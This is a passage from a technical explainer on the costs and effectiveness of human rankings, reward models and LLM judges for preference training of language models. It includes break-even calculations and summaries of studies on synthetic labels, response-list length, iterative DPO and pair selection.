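Stored lists also let researchers compare losses fairly, as Liu and colleagues did, because every policy trains on the same responses and labels. With live scoring, policies trained with different losses soon write different responses and receive different scores. A developer can also inspect stored rankings and remove suspicious lists before training, as the f-RPO researchers did with near-ties. With live scoring, any such filter has to run automatically during training.

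## What a ranking costs

Human ranking costs about the same for every prompt, because someone has to read each new list of responses. A reward model costs a lot up front, because the developer has to pay for the human comparisons used to train it, but very little for each list after that. Which option is cheaper depends mainly on how many lists the developer wants to rank.

### A fixed part and a part per prompt

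Suppose a developer wants rankings of K responses for each of M prompts. With a scalar reward model, the total cost is

$$C_{\text{model}} = \underbrace{n c + T}_{\text{fixed}} + \underbrace{M K (g + s)}_{\text{grows with the prompts}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, $c$ is the price of each comparison, and $T$ is the compute cost of training. Generating one response costs $g$, and scoring it costs $s$. Scoring with a pairwise model costs more because it needs more calls per prompt.

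If people rank the lists, the total is

$$C_{\text{people}} = M (h + K g)$$

where $h$ is the price of one human ranking of K responses. Both formulas include the cost of generating the responses, so it drops out when we compare them. The reward model becomes cheaper once the number of prompts passes

$$M^* = \frac{n c + T}{h - K s}$$

### Published prices for labels

Estimates of the price of one human comparison range from \$0.25 to more than \$10. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers \$0.25 per pair of short responses, estimating that a pair takes about a minute. They paid \$3,000 in total for 10,000 instructions, or \$0.30 each. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates \$0.67 for a pair of Reddit summaries, based on 304 words of reading at \$0.11 per 50 words.

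*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost of \$1.30. Lambert gives a 2026 price of about \$1 or more, sometimes above \$10 per prompt.

The same four sources also price a label from an LLM judge:

| Source | One human label | One LLM-judge label | What the judge's price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | \$0.25 to \$0.30 | \$0.012 | A pool of 13 simulated annotators |
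| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | \$0.67 | \$0.06 | Each pair judged in both orders |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | \$1.30 | \$0.010 for helpfulness, \$0.019 for summaries | 32 votes per pair, plus writing the prompts and responses |
| Lambert, 2026 | \$1 to over \$10 | Under \$0.01 | One piece of feedback from a model such as GPT-4o |

Dubois and colleagues also had a version of their judge that cost \$6 per 1,000 labels instead of \$12. It replaced half the labels with random ones to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators, so only the other half needed a call to a language model.

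The human prices are hard to compare because they cover different work. The \$1.30 figure comes from a 2022 Anthropic red-teaming project that paid crowdworkers at least \$60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The workers held conversations with a model and tried to provoke harmful answers, so \$1.30 may be too high for choosing between two finished responses. But it covers only the workers' pay. The estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also leaves out some costs, namely training annotators, the higher price of experts and setting up the LLM judge.

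Buying labels from a specialist company adds further costs and delays. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as worth about \$500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At \$1 to \$10 per comparison, that would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. The developer can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems, and has to book work in high-demand fields, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a finished model.

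The judge prices don't apply to a reward model, because an LLM judge often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a scalar reward model generates no text. We can roughly estimate the reward model's price from rates that Banerjee and colleagues took from the July 2026 price list of Groq, a company that runs open models for customers. Groq charged \$0.05 per million tokens read and \$0.08 per million tokens written for an 8-billion-parameter language model. A scalar reward model of the same size needs about the same computation per token read, so scoring a 1,000-token input should cost about \$0.00005.

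In *Human or Synthetic?*, labeling about 106,000 pairs for the helpfulness task cost \$1,052.67, while generating the text to be labeled cost \$15.56. Nearly three quarters of the labeling cost was for text that the judge wrote. The judge read only about 280 tokens per vote, so an 8-billion-parameter scalar model could have scored both responses in every pair for about \$3. The experiment did not test whether the scalar model's labels would have been as good.

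### An example with 60,000 prompts

The figures in this example are calculated from assumed quantities. A developer wants a full ranking of eight responses to each of 60,000 prompts.

A person who ranks eight responses by comparing two at a time needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and 15 comparisons with two outcomes each can distinguish only 32,768. At \$1.30 per comparison, one ranking costs \$20.80 and all 60,000 rankings cost \$1,248,000.

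A reward model has to score 480,000 responses. Assume it has 8 billion parameters and reads 1,000 tokens each time, half of them the prompt and half the response. A network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so the total is

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 1{,}000 \times 480{,}000 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{18}$$

A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 5.3 hours. At Groq's rate for input tokens, the same work would cost \$24, or \$4.50 per GPU-hour.

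Generating the responses with a policy of the same size means reading 240 million tokens of prompts and writing 240 million tokens of responses, which costs \$31 at the same company's rates. A time measured for AlpacaFarm suggests a higher cost. Dubois and colleagues needed about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs to sample 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 480,000 responses would take 48 GPU-hours, or \$216 at \$4.50 each. Generating takes longer than scoring because a model produces tokens one at a time but can read a finished response all at once.

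The reward model also has to be trained. If that takes 100,000 human comparisons, they cost \$130,000. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over those pairs needs about 6.7 GPU-hours, or \$30. Lambert writes that working out a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs, but even 100 times would add only \$3,000.

| Cost | People rank the lists | Reward model ranks the lists |
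|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | \$1,248,000 | \$130,000 |
| Computation to train the reward model | None | \$30 to \$3,000 |
| Generating the responses | \$31 to \$216 | \$31 to \$216 |
| Scoring the responses | None | \$24 |
| Total | About \$1.25 million | \$130,000 to \$133,000 |

The reward model costs about a tenth as much, and nearly all of that pays for human labels. If we ignore the small computing costs, the two options cost the same at

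$$M^* \approx \frac{130{,}000}{20.80} = 6{,}250 \text{ prompts}$$

For 2,000 prompts, human rankings would cost \$41,600, much less than using the reward model. Beyond the break-even point, each additional 1,000 prompts costs \$20,800 with human rankings and \$1 to \$4 with the reward model.

The difference in time is as large. At a minute per comparison, the human rankings would take 16,000 hours. A team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, would need ten weeks of full-time labeling, while the reward model would need an afternoon on one GPU. The same team would first need just over a week to label the reward model's training data.

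### Changing the assumptions

The least certain number in the example is the price of a human comparison, but the break-even point doesn't depend on it. Let $q$ be the number of comparisons needed to rank one list. If the same people label the reward model's training data and rank the lists, then $h = qc$, and with negligible computing costs

$$M^* \approx \frac{n c}{q c} = \frac{n}{q} = \frac{100{,}000}{16} = 6{,}250$$

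At \$0.25 per comparison, having people rank the 60,000 lists would cost \$240,000, while the human labels for training the reward model would cost \$25,000. At \$10 per comparison, the costs would be \$9.6 million and \$1 million. A higher price increases the savings but doesn't change the break-even point, which depends only on how many comparisons are needed to train the reward model and how many a person makes to rank each list.

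That second number falls sharply if a labeler ranks all eight responses in one sitting and reads each only once. If pay is proportional to the amount of reading, ranking a list costs as much as four comparisons, or \$5.20. The human total then drops to \$312,000 and the break-even point rises to 25,000 prompts. This estimate of the human cost is probably too low, because the labeler also has to think about how to order the responses after reading them.

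The same saving applies to the reward model's training data, which InstructGPT's labelers also produced by ranking lists. If one ranked list can replace 16 separate comparisons, 6,250 lists can replace the 100,000 comparisons. At \$5.20 per list, they cost \$32,500, and the break-even point is again 6,250 prompts. A reward model therefore saves money when the developer wants more lists ranked than people had to rank to train it.

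Shorter lists and partial rankings also favor people:

| What people provide for each prompt | Equivalent comparisons | Human cost for 60,000 prompts | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two responses | 1 | \$78,000 | 100,000 prompts |
| The full order of eight, in one sitting | 4 | \$312,000 | 25,000 prompts |
| The full order of four | 5 | \$390,000 | 20,000 prompts |
| The best and worst of eight | 10 | \$780,000 | 10,000 prompts |
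| The full order of eight | 16 | \$1,248,000 | 6,250 prompts |

All rows assume a reward model trained on 100,000 separate comparisons at \$1.30 each. Except in the one-sitting row, people compare two responses at a time, and the numbers are worst cases. A developer who wants only one pair compared for each of 60,000 prompts would pay \$78,000 for human labels, which is less than the reward model's training data costs. The reward model's savings come largely from ranking long lists of responses.

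Training in several rounds has the opposite effect. If the developer samples new lists after each round, three rounds of human ranking cost \$3.7 million. The reward model's computing costs also triple, but only to a few hundred dollars. It may also need new human comparisons because the policy's responses change during training. Collecting 20,000 more before each of the second and third rounds would bring the reward model's total cost to about \$182,000.

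Speed matters more than price when responses are scored during training. In AlpacaFarm, PPO sampled 512 responses at each training step and did best after 40 to 80 steps, so the reward model scored roughly 20,000 to 41,000 responses in less than two hours of training. At a minute per response, one person would need at least 340 hours to rate them, and training would have to pause at each step until the ratings were done.

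Longer responses and bigger policies raise the computing costs, but not enough to change the comparison. Groq charged \$0.29 per million tokens read and \$0.59 per million written for Qwen3-32B. If a policy of that size wrote 10,000 tokens per response, generating the 480,000 responses would cost about \$2,900 and scoring them about \$250. Human rankings would also become far more expensive, because annotators would have to read such long responses.

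Using a reward model that someone else has trained removes most of the fixed cost. Lambert notes that many teams start with one, or with AI feedback, because collecting human comparisons is demanding. The developer should still check that the model agrees with people on the task at hand. If this check takes 2,000 human comparisons, it costs \$2,600, and the model becomes cheaper than human ranking after 125 lists of eight responses.

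An LLM judge also needs no new human training data. At \$0.01 per pair, the price with 32 votes in *Human or Synthetic?*, judging all 28 pairs for each of the 60,000 prompts would cost about \$17,000. That is about 700 times the \$24 for scoring with a reward model, but far less than the \$130,000 for training one. A custom reward model would become cheaper than the judge only after about 470,000 prompts. For a smaller project, a developer needs a reason other than price to build one, such as a closer match to its own labelers' preferences.

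AlpacaFarm suggests that human labels can be worth paying for. Dubois and colleagues used PPO to train policies against reward models that had learned from either human or GPT-4 labels, then asked people to compare the policies' responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The policy trained with human labels won 55% of comparisons, the one trained with GPT-4 labels won 50%, and the starting policy won 44%. The human labels cost \$3,000 and raised the win rate about 5 points more than GPT-4's cheaper labels did. Today's model judges are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, so the gap may now be smaller.

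### What a fixed budget buys

A cheap ranking is worth using only if it trains the policy nearly as well as an expensive one. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues compared policies trained on human preference data with policies trained on synthetic preference data, using the same budget for each. They used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and two tasks, helpful dialogue and summarization.

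To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote prompts in the role of randomly chosen characters, such as a person with a particular job, and then wrote two responses to each prompt. Qwen3-32B judged each pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and the majority vote became the label. The human data came from existing public datasets, priced at \$1.30 per pair. For each dataset and budget, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the preferred responses and then trained it on the pairs with DPO. Another LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's responses with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts.

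\$1,000 buys 769 human pairs, about 98,000 synthetic dialogue pairs or about 52,000 synthetic summary pairs. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget from \$100 to \$1,000. Most of its gain came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rates leveled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on dialogue dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to \$1,000, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

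Banerjee and colleagues think the limit is the quality of the synthetic data, since one small model wrote all of it and one judge labeled it. More samples from the same source probably add less and less new information. The low price of rankings from a reward model can therefore tempt a developer to keep adding them long after they have stopped helping.

Policies trained on human data improved more slowly but kept improving. The researchers added a \$13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000 pairs. On dialogue, policies trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators followed explicit guidelines, then overtook the best synthetic results for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, policies trained on human data never caught up. The best Llama policy trained on human data won 59% of comparisons, against 72% for the best one trained on synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from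 41% with no training to 20% with 230 human pairs, then rose to 42% with 6,000 and 53% with 12,000.

On average, splitting \$13,000 between human and synthetic pairs gave worse results than spending it all on the better source, for nearly every model and task. Synthetic dialogue pairs were so cheap that even a budget with 90% for human data would buy about 14 of them for each human pair. The researchers therefore tested budgets with 95% to 99% for human data, where the numbers of pairs are closer. Llama's summaries won between 52% and 56% of the time with a mixture, less than with either source alone. The researchers tested only naive mixing, not whether people could add more value by labeling the pairs that are hardest for the judge.

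The results are weak evidence about whether people or models give better labels, because the prompts and responses also differed between the human and synthetic data. In summarization, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first \$100, which buys about 5,200 pairs. That is about half as many as the 10,000 human pairs in the \$13,000 budget, so the low price of synthetic labels can't explain the gap. More likely, the gap arose because the human-labeled summaries came from older models and the first stage of training taught the policy to imitate them. The researchers could have isolated the labeler's effect by asking people to label the synthetic pairs.

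The human datasets also differed. On dialogue, policies trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset did worse than the untrained models in all three families. Its labels come from the scores of Reddit comments, which reflect humor and visibility as well as helpfulness. No annotator compared the responses, so the dataset is also a questionable test of what \$1.30 per pair would buy.

The main finding about cost holds when the price of human labels changes. Banerjee and colleagues redrew the curves at prices from \$1.00 to \$1.60, and synthetic data still led at low budgets. At a price of \$0.25, the same money would buy about five times as many human pairs, but the largest matched budget would still buy only 4,000.

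The evaluation is less reliable. On 50 dialogue comparisons, the LLM judge agreed with the two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 80%. On 50 summary comparisons, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66%, and the annotators agreed with each other only 60%. The annotators were two of the researchers, and 50 comparisons per task is a small sample.

The synthetic labels in this study came from an LLM judge, so the study also doesn't show how well a trained reward model would do on the same budget. Scoring responses with a reward model would cost almost nothing, but \$1,000 would buy only 769 human comparisons to train it on. At these budgets, using a reward model makes sense only if the developer can download one that is already trained.

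### The human work behind a strong reward model

The reward models that developers can download also depend on human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe training eight such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. Buying 26 million human labels at \$1.30 each would have cost about \$34 million, so they used human annotators only in the first of two stages.

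The first stage collected about a million pairs over eight rounds. Human annotators labeled some of them. They had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. A group of LLM judges labeled the rest, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained the reward model on the judges' labels and tested it on the human ones.

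To make the most of this work, each round looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. For each human-labeled pair, the procedure then retrieved $k$ similar unlabeled pairs:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

(The brackets mean rounding up.) Each pair that the reward model got wrong led to eight new pairs. A pair it got right narrowly, with p = 0.6, led to four, and one it got right confidently, with p = 0.9, led to one. Comparisons chosen this way are probably more useful than random ones, so a developer who selects them well can reduce $n$, the number of comparisons in the cost formula.

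The second stage used no human annotators. It selected from the remaining pairs with the help of two reward models, the best one from the first stage and one trained only on human-verified labels. If the best first-stage model confidently predicted a pair's existing label, the pair went into the training data without further checks, which saved the cost of running an LLM judge.

The resulting models performed well for their size. The one with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 across seven reward-model benchmarks, while an earlier open model with 70 billion averaged 73.8. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, averaged 70.9, about the same as GPT-4o used as a judge (70.4). This smallest model could score the 480,000 responses in our example in about 24 minutes on one GPU.

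These results also depended on human work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately and found that the human labels, the human examples shown to the judges and the strict annotation rules all mattered. People labeled only some of the million pairs in the first stage, so at \$1.30 per label their work cost at most \$1.3 million. But a label that involves a web search or running code probably costs more than \$1.30. Many of the public pairs also came with human labels that earlier projects had already paid for.

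## How results change with more responses, prompts and rounds

A developer who can generate and rank a list of responses for less than a cent can afford far more rankings than people could produce. The developer can rank more responses per prompt, use more prompts, or run repeated rounds, sampling and ranking responses from the updated policy in each new round. Each of these helps up to a point, but adding responses per prompt stops helping early unless the developer also changes which responses the policy trains on.

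### Longer lists

A common method is to train the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a short list. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of lengthening the list from 5 responses to 200. They started from two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one fine-tuned on conversations and the other the finished chat model. Each of these four policies answered the prompts in UltraFeedback at a temperature of 0.8, and ArmoRM scored the responses.

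The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for short lists:

| Training pair | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7.5% | 6.9% | 23.8% | 17.6% |
| Best and worst of 2 | 10.7% | 15.1% | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| Best and worst of 5 | 16.6% | 16.0% | 45.2% | 31.0% |

Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 31.86% to 45.23%, a larger gain than using the first two had produced. The same change improved Mistral-7B by less than a point. More responses give clearer pairs because the best and worst scores are farther apart. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two responses and 2.3 with five.

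The gains from this recipe soon stopped as the number of responses per prompt rose above five. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 46.9% with 20 responses per prompt, then fell to 43.0% with 60, 43.1% with 200 and 42.0% with 400. The other three policies fluctuated or eventually declined.

### Which response to reject

To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. From these they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, and they trained each of four starting policies separately on each kind of pair, producing 84 new policies.

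They repeated part of the experiment with 400 responses per prompt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The win rates were:

| Rejected response | Preferred response: highest score | Preferred response: near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% | |

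The lowest-scoring response worked badly as the rejected response, and replacing it with one scoring near μ − 2σ raised the win rate by 7 points in the first column and 11 in the second. Rejecting a response that scored near the top also worked badly, because the policy then had to learn from two good responses that hardly differed.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that it is best to take the rejected response from μ − 2σ. The first column supports a looser rule, since taking it from anywhere between μ − 2σ and the mean, inclusive, gave nearly the same result, and a one-point difference means little on a test of 805 questions.

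Their explanation starts from how far apart the extremes lie. For large n, the expected highest and lowest of n normally distributed scores are approximately

$$\mu \pm \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

so the gap between them keeps growing with the list. A pair with a huge gap is easy to get right, its loss soon approaches zero, and the policy learns little more from it. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the policy then overfits to quirks of the outliers. The training loss was indeed lowest for pairs of the highest and lowest responses.

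The size of the gap cannot be the whole explanation. The DPO loss contains the policy's own scores and not the reward model's, so a large gap matters only if it makes the pair easier for the policy to separate. Gap size also doesn't explain why the two ends of the list gave different results. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest response is about as far from μ − 2σ as the lowest is from μ + 2σ, yet the first pairing gave 49.1% and the second 39.4%. The lowest responses seem to be the problem. The worst of 400 attempts may be garbled or cut off, and a policy that almost never writes such text gains little from learning to avoid it. The experiments did not test this explanation.

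For practical use, Xiao and colleagues propose a simple rule:

1. Sample n responses and score them all.
2. Take five of them at random and reject the lowest-scoring of the five.
3. Prefer the highest-scoring of all n.

The lowest of five scores is meant to stand in for μ − 2σ. For normally distributed scores, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is closer to μ − σ, but the table shows that this hardly matters. With the new rule, all four policies improved as the number of responses grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped slightly between 100 and 200. Replacing ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model gave a similar curve that rose and then leveled off.

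The improvement is modest for the number of extra responses it requires. With 400 responses per prompt and a rejected response near μ − 2σ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate was about 4 points higher than with the best and worst of five. That took 80 times as many responses and gained less than a third as much as going from two to five. *SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* had already reported 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO with five responses per prompt, so better training settings or another loss can help as much as hundreds of extra samples. Using more responses also made little difference on other tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policy scored 76.9% after training with five responses per prompt and 77.3% with 200.

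If scores are normally distributed, each additional response raises the expected highest score by less. That score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for 5 responses, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Going from 5 to 20 responses therefore adds about three times as much as going from 100 to 200. These gains are in the reward model's score, and selecting from more responses increases the effect of the model's errors.

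### More prompts

UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts, so ranking 200 responses per prompt requires about 12 million responses. The same number would give five responses to each of 2.4 million prompts. Xiao and colleagues kept the prompts fixed, so their results do not show whether it is better to add responses per prompt or to add prompts.

Extra prompts also seem to stop helping fairly soon if the pairs are good. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on datasets with one pair per prompt, so each additional pair meant an additional prompt. With the best selection methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 pairs chosen at random. A reward model needed more data, about 40,000 selected pairs, to match one trained on the full dataset without such selection.

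The answer also depends on the loss. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with SimPO or IPO, another relative of DPO, random pairs did far better than they had with DPO, but only with large datasets. A developer using one of these losses may therefore get more from additional prompts.

Results depend on the kind of prompts as well as their number. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each of five public preference datasets with identical settings. TuluDPO, a broad mixture, raised the model's average score on 14 tests from 50.1% to 54.0%. Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks, left the average almost unchanged at 50.2% but raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9% to 70.7%.

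Djuhera and colleagues then used model-generated labels to shrink the data. An LLM judge rated the prompts, and a reward model rescored both responses in every pair. They used the results to assemble UltraMix, which draws on all five datasets. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and policies trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

In four of the five datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the labels it disagreed with are probably wrong, but reward models also disagree with people on a quarter or more of ordinary pairs, so the rescoring doesn't show how many. Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering by the reward model's scores alone or by prompt quality alone was not enough, and UltraMix uses both.

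### More rounds

The third use of reward-model labels is iterative DPO. Before each round, the updated policy generates new responses and the same reward model scores them, as in the RRHF runs with repeated sampling, so no new human labels are needed. DPO then trains the policy on the new pairs, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.

Changing the reference model has a consequence that we can calculate from the formula in the first section. The best policy for a reward $r$ multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. If every round reached this optimum, the policy after T rounds would be

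$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same policy that a single round would produce with β divided by T, so each round lets the policy move further from where it began. If the four responses with scores 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.5 are the only possible ones and start out equally likely, then with β = 1 the top response has a probability of 53% after one round, 74% after two and 88% after three. Real training stops short of the optimum, so a second round also helps by continuing the training.

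In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether each round should use the policy's own responses. They trained five models for two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, where other models had written the responses, or from the current policy, which wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small pairwise reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, labeled all the pairs.

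The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Other" means responses from other models, and "own" means on-policy responses.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Other, then other | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
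| Other, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Own, then other | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Llama did best when trained on its own responses in both rounds, and the second round added slightly more than the first. Zephyr, which had no earlier preference training, needed to train on other models' responses first. A second round on its own responses then raised its win rate by 12.5 points, whereas using its own responses in both rounds left it at 19.2%. The remaining three models did better with other models' responses from every starting point, but most differences were under 2 points.

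Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, the policy is weak and its two responses are often both poor and similar, so a label on them gives little information about what a good response looks like. The policy needs varied pairs at this stage. Later, it can write good responses itself, and their quality matters more.

To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An LLM judge rated these responses above UltraFeedback's, but the two responses in each pair were more alike than in UltraFeedback. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's pairs. In a second round, after training on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points and UltraFeedback's pairs added 3.0. This fits the two stages. But Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points in that second round,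 so training a policy on text it would itself write probably matters too.

The study includes a test for choosing the next round's data. For each of 2,000 prompts, the reward model compares two responses from the current policy with two from the existing dataset, in all four pairings. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the next round should use them. Before training, Llama's responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Across five models with three starting points each, the test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, though many of the differences were too small to matter. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass through the training data.

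A second round of training can make a model worse. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with the SLiC-HF loss, training Llama on other models' responses and then on its own reduced its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. They had no firm explanation for the drop.

Generating more responses per prompt can also substitute for extra rounds of training. Sun and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.5% with two responses per prompt and two rounds. Xiao and colleagues reached 45.2% in one round using the best and worst of five responses. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reward models, but a developer with two responses per prompt should probably generate more before adding another round.

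### Choosing pairs before and after labeling

A list of eight responses contains 28 pairs. If people provide the labels, a developer can afford to label only a few of those pairs and has to choose them before knowing anyone's preference. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats this choice as an experimental design problem. Its method generates many responses, since they are cheap to generate, and then looks for the set of pairs whose labels would improve the policy most.

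Their criterion uses two matrices. The first, $\Sigma_D$, describes what a set of pairs can teach. For a pair $e$, let $g_e$ be the gradient of the difference between the two DPO scores with respect to the policy's parameters. If the design $D$ selects pairs with given probabilities, then $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $g_e g_e^{\top}$ over those pairs. The second matrix, $I$, measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters what the policy writes. With n labels, the gap between the trained policy and the best possible one is, with high probability, at most

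$$\frac{C}{n}\, \operatorname{tr}\!\left(I\, \Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right)$$

where C is a constant, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and † marks a generalized inverse. The trace is large if the chosen pairs rarely test something that matters to the policy's output. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same trace, so no cleverer way of using the labels could escape it.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that a policy can vary in only two ways, accuracy and tone, that accuracy matters four times as much, and that each pair tests one of them. If a share p of the labels goes to tone, the trace is

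$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{4}{1-p}$$

The minimum is 9, at p = 1/3. An even split gives 10, so it needs 11% more labels for the same guarantee. Spending 90% of the labels on tone gives 41, so it needs more than four times as many labels as the best split. The best split still spends a third of the labels on tone, the less important trait, because the policy would learn nothing about tone without any labels for it.

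Calculating the design requires no preference labels, but it does require the best policy's parameters, which are not yet known. Han and colleagues substitute the reference model's parameters and, for real language models, use the network's internal state at the last token instead of the full gradient. In simulations, this approximation worked almost as well as the true optimum. Favoring the responses the reference model was most likely to write did worse than picking pairs at random.

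They tested the method on two language-model tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 175 pairs, and a sentiment classifier measured the reward. One version of the method selected 175 prompts out of 1,000, and another selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each of 175 prompts. Both led to higher reward than arbitrary pairs at the same distance from the reference model. In the second task, they selected half or 60% of 160,800 human-labeled pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data to train Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4.1 compared each policy's responses with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. Policies trained on the selected pairs had a higher win rate than policies trained on an equal number of unselected pairs at every sampling temperature tested. But the baseline used the first pairs in the dataset, which makes it weak, and the dialogue test used only 500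 prompts per setting.

Han and colleagues choose all pairs in advance, while ActiveUltraFeedback chooses them in batches. Thirty open models answer every prompt. A reward model then predicts each response's score with a margin of uncertainty, and a selection method picks two responses. An LLM judge labels that pair, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far before the next batch.

DeltaUCB, one of the two new selection methods, picks the pair that could plausibly have the largest gap in score. If the predicted scores are 1.0 ± 0.2 for response P, 0.8 ± 1.0 for Q and −0.5 ± 0.3 for R, the gap between P and R could be as large as 2.0, but the gap between Q and R could be 2.6, so DeltaUCB sends Q and R to the judge. It chooses Q over P because Q's score is much less certain. The other new method, DRTS, draws a random score for each response from its range of plausible scores and picks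 the responses with the highest and lowest draws.

Melikidze and colleagues used each method to build a dataset from UltraFeedback's prompts, then trained a policy and a separate reward model on each dataset, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The gains are percentage-point increases in the policy's average score over four tests and in the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2.

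| How the method picks the pair | Responses to judge per prompt | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

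Double Thompson sampling, an established method for finding the best option with few comparisons, did worse than random choice because it tends to pair two strong responses. Xiao and colleagues saw the same problem when both responses came from near the top of the list. Pairing a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model requires no judge. This method produced the best policy but a poor reward model, and it did much worse with IPO and SimPO.

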